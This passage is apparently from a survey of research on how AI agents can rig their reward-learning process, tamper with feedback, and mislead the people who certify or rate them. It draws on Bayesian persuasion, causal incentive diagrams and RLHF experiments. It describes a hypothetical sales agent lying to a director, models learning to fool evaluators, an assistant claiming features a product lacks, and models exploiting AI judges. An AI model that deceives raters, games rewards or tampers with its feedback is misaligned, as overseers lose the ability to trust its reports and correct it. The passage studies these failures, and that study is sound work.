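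There are four possible worlds, labelled by the mother's answer and then the father's: BB, BD, DB and DD. A *learning process* $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ of each reward function $R$ after a history $h$, the record of what the agent did and observed. An answer of "banker" from either parent makes the child assign probability 1 to $R_B$. Whether this process is sound depends on the child's *prior* $\xi$, its beliefs about the parents before asking.

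Suppose the parents always agree, and the child thinks BB and DD equally likely. The right career is then a fact that exists before the child asks, and either parent will reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this *uninfluenceable*. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns goals to worlds, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

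where $\mu$ runs over the possible worlds. The agent's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they have no effect on which goal belongs to that world.

Now suppose the parents answer independently, so that each of the four worlds has probability 1/4. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half. The process is *unriggable*, which means that the expected goal,

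$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and remains so from any later point in the interaction. Here it is always $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$.

The child still has some influence, however. In world BD it ends up a banker if it asks the mother and a doctor if it asks the father, so the world alone doesn't determine the goal. If the mother says "banker", the child is certain of $R_B$ while BB and BD remain equally likely, so any rule $\eta$ would have to assign $R_B$ to BD. If the father says "doctor", the child is certain of $R_D$ while DD and BD remain equally likely, so $\eta$ would also have to assign $R_D$ to BD, which contradicts the first assignment.

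In the third case, the child knows beforehand that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The expected goal is $R_B$ if it asks her and $R_D$ if it asks him. This process is *riggable* because the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. A child that maximises reward asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. Like the sales agent that found the careless deputy, it gets the answer it wants without lying.

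A riggable process can make an agent choose something that is worse by every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the goal turns out to be. The child still asks her, because that earns it 9 points and asking the father earns it 1. But asking her is worse than asking him under both reward functions, yielding 9 instead of 10 under the banker's and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads the agent to do so.

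They also trained simple agents on the example, in a grid of twelve squares with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father stood one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east, and each turn reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent learned to walk to her for the answer and then to the money. Its total reward was 9.5, though going straight to the money would have given 9.9.

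When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither of them. Until it asked, the process treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so the agent went for the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. By the parents' unanimous answer, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9. The sales agent's list didn't include avoiding the certifier, though people do this when they don't ask a question because they expect an unwelcome answer.

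### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggability only stops an agent from changing its reward function on average. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Either way, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

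A theorem shows that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds. The counterpart has the same expected reward function after every complete history and gives each observation the same probability, so the two processes lead to the same best behaviour.

This is only limited reassurance, because an uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one if its rule $\eta$ assigns the wrong goals to worlds. For example, a child who always does the opposite of what the mother advises is following an uninfluenceable process. In the career example with independent answers, the matching uninfluenceable process gives the child the goal $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ in world BB and an even mixture of the two careers in BD. When the mother says "banker", these average out to exactly $R_B$,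 as the theorem requires, but she doesn't mean that the child should count being a doctor as negative in BB. The matching process also leads to the same behaviour, so the agent in the chess example would still swap its rewards and lose on purpose.

One critic, who works on similar mathematical safety properties, thinks this approach is probably a dead end. For example, a reward function could measure how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and the learning process could prevent the agent from affecting the choice of that function. The process would count as unriggable, but the agent would have a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The critic would like further constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. The critic also worries that an agent whose prior rules out influence, in a world where influence is plainly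 possible, would have strange beliefs and might act on them dangerously.

The smiling example is right, and it matters for certificates. "Contract signed by 30 June" is a fixed goal, and a process that always gives the same goal is trivially uninfluenceable. So the sales agent can't rig its goal, but it can still lie to the director. The theory is about agents that change what counts as success, which is only one way to exploit a certifier.

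Human preferences also change without AI, which makes AI influence harder to define. Under the definition in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), an AI has an incentive to influence someone towards a set of preferences if its best policy makes those preferences the most likely result, and they would not have been the most likely if the AI had done nothing. This offers a way to handle a goal-setter who approves of the outcome only because the agent changed what they care about, though in practice nobody can observe what the goal-setter would have wanted if left alone.

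### Paths from an action to a reward

Causal diagrams cover the smiling teacher and the deceived director as well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision, $D$, and another is its utility, $U$, the quantity it tries to maximise. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if controlling $X$ is a means of getting utility. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

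$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have under some decision $d$, while the actual decision's other effects stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from $D$ through $X$ to $U$.

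One example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. For example, it could recommend posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect the clicks, but the system's decision can't affect those opinions, so it can't have an incentive to change them.

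Feedback tampering follows the same pattern. In Everitt and Hutter's diagram, the designers want the agent's action to change the world and that change to produce the reward. But the action can also affect the reward by changing the reward function, perhaps through the feedback that updates it. Their example is another version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and visiting the user corrects it. Two other squares switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximises its reward does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything.

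In the diagram for the sales agent, one chain runs from the quality of its offer to the director's belief, then to the signature and the agent's reward. Another runs to the same belief from the claims the agent makes in its emails. Even an honest agent therefore has an incentive to influence the director's belief, and the diagram doesn't distinguish informing the director from deceiving the director. No arrow leads from the hospital's satisfaction a year later to the agent's reward, so the agent has no incentive to look after it.

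Diagrams are better at ruling incentives out than at finding them. The agent can't gain by controlling a variable if no chain runs through it, but a chain only makes an incentive possible, because the effect along it might be zero. Drawing the diagram also requires knowing the causal relationships, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show which of two incentives is stronger. To predict whether the agent will improve its offer or write the misleading email, you still need to know how likely each is to work, what resources it takes and what penalties it risks. Some proposed fixes aim to break the chain, for example by basing the reward on the feedback people would have given without the agent's influence.

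An incentive is also different from an intention. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an incentive depends on whether the best policies would benefit from control over something, while an intention depends on why the agent chose its policy. A recommendation system could make its users angrier without intending to, because training favoured whatever raised clicks.

### How well language models fit the theory

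Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows the causal structure and the relevant probabilities. The child knows that its goal will come from a parent's answer, how likely each answer is, and the reward for each career, and it plans accordingly. Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent learns while acting in the environment that produces its rewards. They expect many of their results to hold in some form when data collection and learning happen separately, but they leave the details to later work. In an earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter warned against over-interpreting results about ideal reasoners when dealing with neural networks, which learn imperfectly from new data, but they expected agents to come closer to the ideal as the agents became more intelligent.

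A language model in RLHF training only partly fits these assumptions. It can be trained without any information about raters or a reward model. Training usually credits each answer only with its own score, not for its effect on later ratings, so it puts little pressure on the model to rig the next version of its reward model the way the child rigs its career.

There is still pressure towards answers that score well now, and this can produce misleading behaviour without any planning. The proof by Lang and colleagues concerns the policy that looks best to evaluators who see only part of what happened. If none of the truly best policies looks best to them, then compared with those policies, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, give up real value to correct an unfairly low impression, or do both. A doctoral student might do the second by spending research time on progress reports.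 The result holds whether planning or blind trial and error produced the policy. Everitt and Hutter make a similar allowance when they borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension".

Wang and Huang use a standard argument from economics to avoid the question of what goes on inside the model. They require only that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum, and propose checking whether its choices stay consistent as budgets and prices change.

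The planning theory fits an AI agent at work much better. The sales agent can read its goal in its instructions, look up who has authority to sign, and write out a plan before acting. It doesn't know the probabilities, so it has to guess how carefully the director will check.

The calculation for the two hospitals also assumed that the agent wants only the signature, and experiments are needed to find out what trained models aim at. An agent that also gave some weight to the hospital's interests would subtract the harm of the lie from the value of lying. At the difficult hospital, lying was worth 65 and honest selling 10, so the agent would sell honestly if it put that harm at more than 55.

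## How far can a careful certifier be misled?

The calculations for the two hospitals assumed that a lie convinces the director nine times out of ten, which makes the director rather gullible. A director who knew that the agent only wants a signature, and discounted everything it wrote accordingly, would be harder to fool. Economists have worked out how much harder for an ideally rational certifier, and found that the agent can still steer such a person a long way without lying.

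### A prosecutor who never lies

In the standard example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The judge and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares only about reaching the right verdict, and so convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor decides how to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order) but must report the result in full, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

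With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with one that always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is deliberately a little blurred. It always incriminates a guilty defendant, and it incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge, seeing an incriminating result, works out that

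$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5,$$

which is just enough to convict. So the judge convicts 60 people out of 100, knowing that 70 of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge hasn't made a mistake by convicting those 60. This gives the right verdict in 70 cases, 30 of them convictions and 40 acquittals. But acquitting everybody without an investigation would also have been right in 70 cases, so the evidence has helped only the prosecutor.

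One thing holds the prosecutor back. The judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief held before it, here 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An investigation can spread the beliefs out but can't move their average. If the judge starts at $\mu_0$ and convicts at a belief of $t$ or more, the share of convictions $q$ has to satisfy $q \times t \le \mu_0$, and therefore

$$q \le \frac{\mu_0}{t}.$$

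Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes's rule imposes no other constraint. They also prove that a prosecutor who could hide results, or send messages without having to back them up, would do no better against the same judge, so 60% is the ceiling for these prosecutors too. This limit assumes that the prosecutor can't pay or threaten the judge.

By the formula, a high standard limits how often the certifier can be misled. A judge who convicts only at 90% would convict at most a third of defendants. The *false positive rate*, the share of wrong cases that the certifier accepts as right, would fall from 43% (the 3/7 above) to about 5%. In this example all the guilty would still go to prison, because the prosecutor would order a sharper investigation. If no sharper investigation were available, the high standard would let the guilty go.

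Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of real situations that fit their model include a software maker that offers a limited trial version. The payroll firm's agent could propose a trial in a month with few night shifts. The director would see exactly what the software did that month and know why the agent had picked that month, and might still reasonably sign.

But the prosecutor's plan leaves the judge exactly at the threshold for conviction, so if the judge privately requires 51%, nobody gets convicted. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes the prosecutor knows the judge's preferences perfectly, and that this may often be untrue. A certifier who keeps the pass mark private therefore forces the other side to provide more evidence than the minimum. This works less well against a system that gets thousands of verdicts from the same certifier,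 since the system can find the pass mark by trial and error.

### A judge who has to guess how the evidence arose

The 60% ceiling depends on the judge knowing how the investigation works. Giordano (2026), in *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, considers a judge who has only part of that knowledge. A third of the defendants in this example are guilty, so the ceiling would be 2/3 if the judge fully understood the investigation. The investigation produces either report A or report B. The prosecutor truthfully tells the judge that a guilty defendant never gets report B, but doesn't say how often an innocent one does.

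To fill the gap, the judge assumes that half of the innocent get each report. On that assumption, report A goes to the guilty third and to half of the innocent two-thirds, which is another third, so a defendant with report A is guilty with probability 1/2, and the judge convicts. In fact the prosecutor has arranged for everybody to get report A, so the judge convicts every defendant.

The judge's beliefs average out properly only over the imagined investigation, in which a third of defendants get report B and go free. Giordano shows that this works for a whole family of gap-filling rules. Under minor technical conditions, the prosecutor can always get any verdict that would be best under some belief that gives each possibility at least a small chance.

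A real judge might wonder why the prosecutor was so vague about the innocent, and keeping a tally of reports would also help. If a third of reports were supposed to be B, the chance of seeing none in 20 cases would be about 3 in 10,000. Giordano's judge settles on a view of how the process works before any report arrives, and Giordano leaves accumulating evidence to later work. So the result applies best to certifiers who see each case separately and never learn how earlier ones ended, as many people who rate AI output do.

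### A rater who sees only the log

Lang and colleagues model a rater who judges an AI assistant by its log and has the same difficulty. They show that the difficulty would vanish if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. The rater's estimates would then be right on average, so RLHF would not favour appearances over results.

This is consistent with the prosecutor's success against a fully informed judge, because the prosecutor profits from a verdict that flips at 50%. If the judge instead gave a score equal to the believed chance of guilt, the scores would average 30% under any investigation, and the prosecutor would gain nothing by making the investigation less informative. Most certificates are pass-or-fail, so they are more exposed to manipulation than ratings, even with an ideal certifier.

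Actual raters don't know how the assistant behaves, and here the theorem mentioned earlier applies. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best ones don't look best, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation or *overjustification*, or both. Overjustification is what the doctoral student with too many progress reports was doing: giving up real value so that the person judging underestimates the work less. The proof is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value as it looks to the rater. The difference between them is the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

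$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi).$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than a truly best policy, so its left-hand side is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be higher or its underestimation lower.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to install a software package. By default, the log shows errors but stays empty after a success. The assistant can also choose a long log that reports success in tedious detail, or skip the installation, which also leaves the log empty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the installation succeeds half the time, a success is worth 6 and a failure −2, and the long log takes 2 off the value of a success. A trusting rater thinks 90% of empty logs mean success, and a sceptical one thinks 10% do.

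| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the trusting rater | Value to the sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the default log | 2 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Installs with the long log | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

Training on the trusting rater's verdicts produces an assistant that does nothing, and training on the sceptic's produces one that clutters the log. A more balanced rater wouldn't help, because skipping the installation always looks better than a default installation. It leaves the same empty log and never risks a visible error. With these figures, the assistant switches from cluttering the log to doing nothing once the rater counts more than one in six empty logs as a success. Lang and colleagues simulated their version and found that the switch happened largely where they had calculated it would.

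Part of the problem is that the training method treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything. When Lang and colleagues gave the method the rater's actual beliefs, it learned the default installation for both kinds of rater. This change didn't always work in the earlier example, where the assistant could hide error messages. A successful installation there looks the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so feedback can't reveal how much the rater minds the suppression. They also call their model of the rater optimistic because it leaves out the ordinary lapses of people doing repetitive work.

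### Raters who don't notice a swapped answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested one such lapse. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better response from each of 20 pairs of AI responses, as raters do in RLHF. For some pairs, a second page then showed a response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. On four of the 20 trials, it showed the response the participant had rejected.

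Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. In 21% of the swapped trials, the reasons participants gave clearly drew on the substituted text. One participant had picked an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus and the Devil. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*. They first showed it with photographs of faces, where people missed 87% of the swaps.

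These people were misled because they didn't pay enough attention to the record, not because anyone persuaded or hurried them. The forged database entry was easy to expose because the director would remember refusing. Asking a rater to confirm one of 20 small judgements gives much less protection, and someone who altered the ratings afterwards could even cite the rater's own explanations to support the changes.

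The finding shouldn't be extended to contracts, though. Participants had nothing at stake and saw only one response at a time on the second page. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs were probably hard to choose between. In a further 35% of the swapped trials, participants gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, so some may have half noticed the swap and not bothered to complain.

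Wu also tested how much such errors would damage a reward model. Swapping 10% of the labels in a training set cut the model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer by 0.9 percentage points, a drop few quality checks would catch. But the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers halved once 16% of the labels were wrong, or 33% for a larger model. Errors on close calls did far more harm than errors on clear ones. With half the labels swapped, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, even though the chosen answer's score kept rising with the number of candidates.

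AI judges had a different weakness. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. With their earlier reasoning still in view, nine almost always corrected this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. When the first answer contained only a choice and no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure worked much better. When told that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the models gave in at a median rate of 91%. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

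### Judges who already hold an opinion

Even for the ideal judge, the starting belief matters a great deal, because it is the numerator of $\mu_0/t$. Suppose the judge thinks that 45% of defendants are guilty when the true figure is still 30%. The prosecutor can now incriminate 9 of every 11 innocent defendants and still leave the judge 50% sure that an incriminated defendant is guilty. The judge, though reasoning correctly from the wrong starting belief, convicts 87% of defendants instead of 60%.

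Real people's opinions also affect how they take in an argument. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge whether specific claims were true. In one condition, an AI adviser (OpenAI's GPT-4o) argued for a randomly chosen side over three rounds, and participants could ask it questions. Much like the sales agent, the adviser had no competitor.

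In the 230 sessions where the adviser argued for the wrong answer, 39% of the judges' first answers had been wrong, and 63% of their final answers were. The judge's first opinion made a large difference:

- **The adviser's false claim matched the judge's first answer.** The judge stayed wrong in 81% of 90 sessions.
- **The false claim contradicted a correct first answer.** The judge switched to the wrong answer in 51% of 140 sessions.

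The adviser did much better when the judge was already wrong, but it also talked judges out of a correct opinion about half the time. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned the adviser's side but not the judge's first opinion, and the claims that people initially got wrong may just have been harder. The 30-point gap is therefore an upper-end guess at the effect of the prior opinion.

Generally sensible views did not protect judges from being misled. With a lone adviser, the mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, while the sceptics' rose from 59% to 64%. When the adviser argued against a correct first answer, 61% of the mainstream judges' final verdicts were wrong, compared with 39% of the sceptics'. This may be because many of the claims concerned details, such as how cloth masks compare with surgical ones, on which a mainstream outlook gives little guidance. The sceptics may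 also have been warier of an AI adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less heated subjects and a newer adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 507 participants judged statements about technologies such as supersonic aircraft, and around half began with a false general belief (for example, that such aircraft never existed). With a lone adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference well within chance. The drop was smaller than for Rahman's mainstream group, but participants' accuracy still did not improve, even though the adviser knew the subject and was right half the time. In both experiments, participants did better after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides.

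An adviser whose side is drawn at random can't choose the side the judge favors. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gave language models that choice. The study recorded each model's own view on some subjective questions, described a judge with the opposite outlook, and let the model pick a side. The models tended to pick the judge's side, but they were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, so siding with the judge wasn't always the better tactic.

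A judge who checks the facts independently can still be misled. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and had them research the answers online. The participants knew that the system was right most of the time but not always. The research made them more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

### Persuaders abler than their judges

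In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a brilliant prosecutor does no better than a competent one. Both can find the 3/7 investigation, and neither can get the judge to convict more than 60% of the time. This limit holds because the judge knows all the possibilities and how likely each result is under each one. Skill starts to matter when the judge lacks some of this knowledge, because a more skilled persuader is better at finding which facts the judge never sees or which false beliefs the judge already holds.

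Some kinds of influence don't fit the model. A persuader much more capable than the judge could raise a possibility the judge had never considered. The judge would have no prior for it, so their beliefs couldn't average out to one. The persuader could also offer an invalid argument whose flaw the judge can't find. The argument would contain no new evidence about the defendant, so it wouldn't change an ideal judge's belief, but it might change a human judge's. None of these theories has a term for the difference in ability, so they can't be used to predict how fast the error rate would rise as the gap grows.

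Experiments offer limited evidence. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges agreed more often with a stronger AI adviser and became less accurate as a result, since the adviser was wrong half the time. Training may matter more than ability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained language models to argue before a weaker AI judge, concludes that the models will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, for instance by limiting how many words they can use. The paper cautions that its set-up differs in important ways from humans overseeing a superhuman system.

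The arguers that faced human judges in the studies by Rahman and Carro were not trained against those judges. They argued for whatever statement the researchers assigned them, even when a cleverer falsehood was available. Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about the average case, not about the worst claim an adversary could find.

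## Do AI systems trained on human approval learn to mislead their judges?

Unlike the AI advisers in those debate experiments, a model in RLHF is trained on its judges' approval, so if judges approve some wrong answers, training can make those answers more common. Lang and colleagues proved that this can happen when raters see only part of what the model did. Researchers disagree about how much it happens in ordinary training, partly because the best-known experiment had serious faults.

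### More approval without more accuracy

Earlier researchers mostly created misleading models on purpose, by instructing them to deceive people or by using a scoring rule they knew could be exploited. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated whether ordinary training would produce such a model by accident.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, a language model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs for puzzles from the APPS benchmark, which counts a program as correct if it passes all the tests for its puzzle, 34 on average.

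For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The *task-specific* one had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The *general* one had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and choose the better of two models' answers. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This crude rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

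People then judged answers from the models before and after training, on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which model had written each answer. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

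| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in all three settings, but evaluators approved wrong answers more often. When the models had task-specific training, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed.

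Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result. The freelancers used their full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Individually, 71% and 76% of evaluators got worse in the two reading settings, and 90% did in the programming one. But three minutes isn't long enough to read 5,000 tokens, so the freelancers must have relied heavily on the model's argument.

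The two models' wrong answers also differed in style. Both models invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending another. The trained model kept to one answer. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

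The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up reading them and relied on tests. These programs often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's own tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but the untrained model's program was clearly laid out and its error was easy to find.

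Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. That may be because the RLHF model wrote faulty programs by accident, with no internal sign that anything was wrong, in which case a better detector wouldn't help much.

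### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, had planned to build on this experiment. They re-ran the reading task with the general reward model and again saw the reward rise during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Even the model that Wen and colleagues had started from chose B 88.5% of the time.

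Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause in the code and found two problems. First, the model was shown only the first 482 tokens of each story in training, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that the shortened one didn't contain enough to settle the answer in 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. Second, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story.

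In most cases, then, the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check whether the answer it gave was right, so the only thing left to improve was how convincing the argument sounded. This is an extreme version of the difficult hospital, where honest work has almost no chance of succeeding.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, told it to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

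Chandna and colleagues also ran a control that kept the new model and instructions but hid the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't be the whole explanation for the original pattern, which disappeared when only the model and instructions changed. The researchers reasonably argue that this makes the original finding look fragile, but the result also contradicts their own summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text.

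Chandna and colleagues also counted reward hacking only if the reward went up and accuracy went down. This would miss a model whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more convincing, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported with human evaluators. New human judgements could settle whether the models learned to mislead people, but Chandna and colleagues didn't collect any. They also re-ran only one of the three settings, since each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

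Chandna and colleagues were less critical of the programming experiment. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the model to write dense code. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The programming result is therefore better supported than the reading results, although it depends on 10 students, and the rise in their error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

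### What the original authors replied

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had built a "model organism", a small system with a known weakness that lets researchers study a problem under controlled conditions. They said they had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception as such, and that many ordinary reward functions can be exploited. They added that popular training software also cuts off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. Chandna and colleagues published this reply alongside their criticism on a web forum, but the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, leaves it out.

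They defended the reward model by arguing that people with limited time can't check a long article either. The first author added that the human judges in an earlier study of AI debate hadn't seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, including a tool that would have exposed invented quotations by marking whether a quotation appeared in the story.

The point about limited time is reasonable, because many raters approve things they can't check. Hiding most of the story from the model being trained is harder to defend, because it removes the honest way of earning approval. According to Chandna and colleagues, the paper never mentioned either choice and described the set-up as "a standard RLHF pipeline". Readers would naturally have taken the results as an estimate of what ordinary training does.

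Despite the criticism, nobody disputes that people approved more wrong answers after training. In the reading task, the evaluators had the passage in front of them although the reward model didn't, so what a model learned by persuading a judge that couldn't check also worked, at least to some extent, on people who could. But the experiment is now weak evidence of how often this happens when the model has the information it needs, and the measured effect is probably too large. Fluri has since made a similar complaint about a wider body of research. In *Position* (2026), he, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that many studies of deception and sycophancy read too much into model behaviour because of vague concepts and weak experimental designs.

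### An assistant that knows the product lacks the feature

In the repaired experiment, the model could give an honest answer, and training made it more accurate. But having the facts isn't always enough. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an AI shopping assistant that often had them. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to its truth. A customer could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone. The researchers controlled whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or didn't know either way.

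Before RLHF, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it had information that the product lacked it, and in 20.9% of those where it had no information. After RLHF, these rates rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The rate also rose from 87.5% to 97.8% when the product did have the feature, so the model was mostly answering yes more often. The payroll firm's agent would do the same if it promised night-shift supplements without looking them up.

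To check whether training had confused the model, Liang and colleagues also asked it about the facts in multiple-choice form and compared the probability it assigned to each answer with what it told the customer. They conclude that the model had stopped reporting the truth more than it had lost track of it. They also counted cases of *paltering*, using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risk. Paltering became more common after training, and each instance did the customer nearly twice as much harm as before.

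OpenAI's o3-mini, not a person, labelled the answers for paltering and other kinds of bullshit. The researchers checked its labels in two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants. The participants barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. o3-mini matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of participants agreed.

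The RLHF models came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, and Liang and colleagues don't specify in their main text whether people or simulated customers gave the ratings. So the experiment is good evidence that training for immediate satisfaction can make an informed assistant say false things, but weaker evidence that human raters in particular have this effect. The damage was also smaller outside the shop, where the different forms of bullshit rose by about 8% to 10% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant.

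### When agreement earns a higher score

A model can also please people through sycophancy, agreeing with a belief they state or imply even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes this worse.

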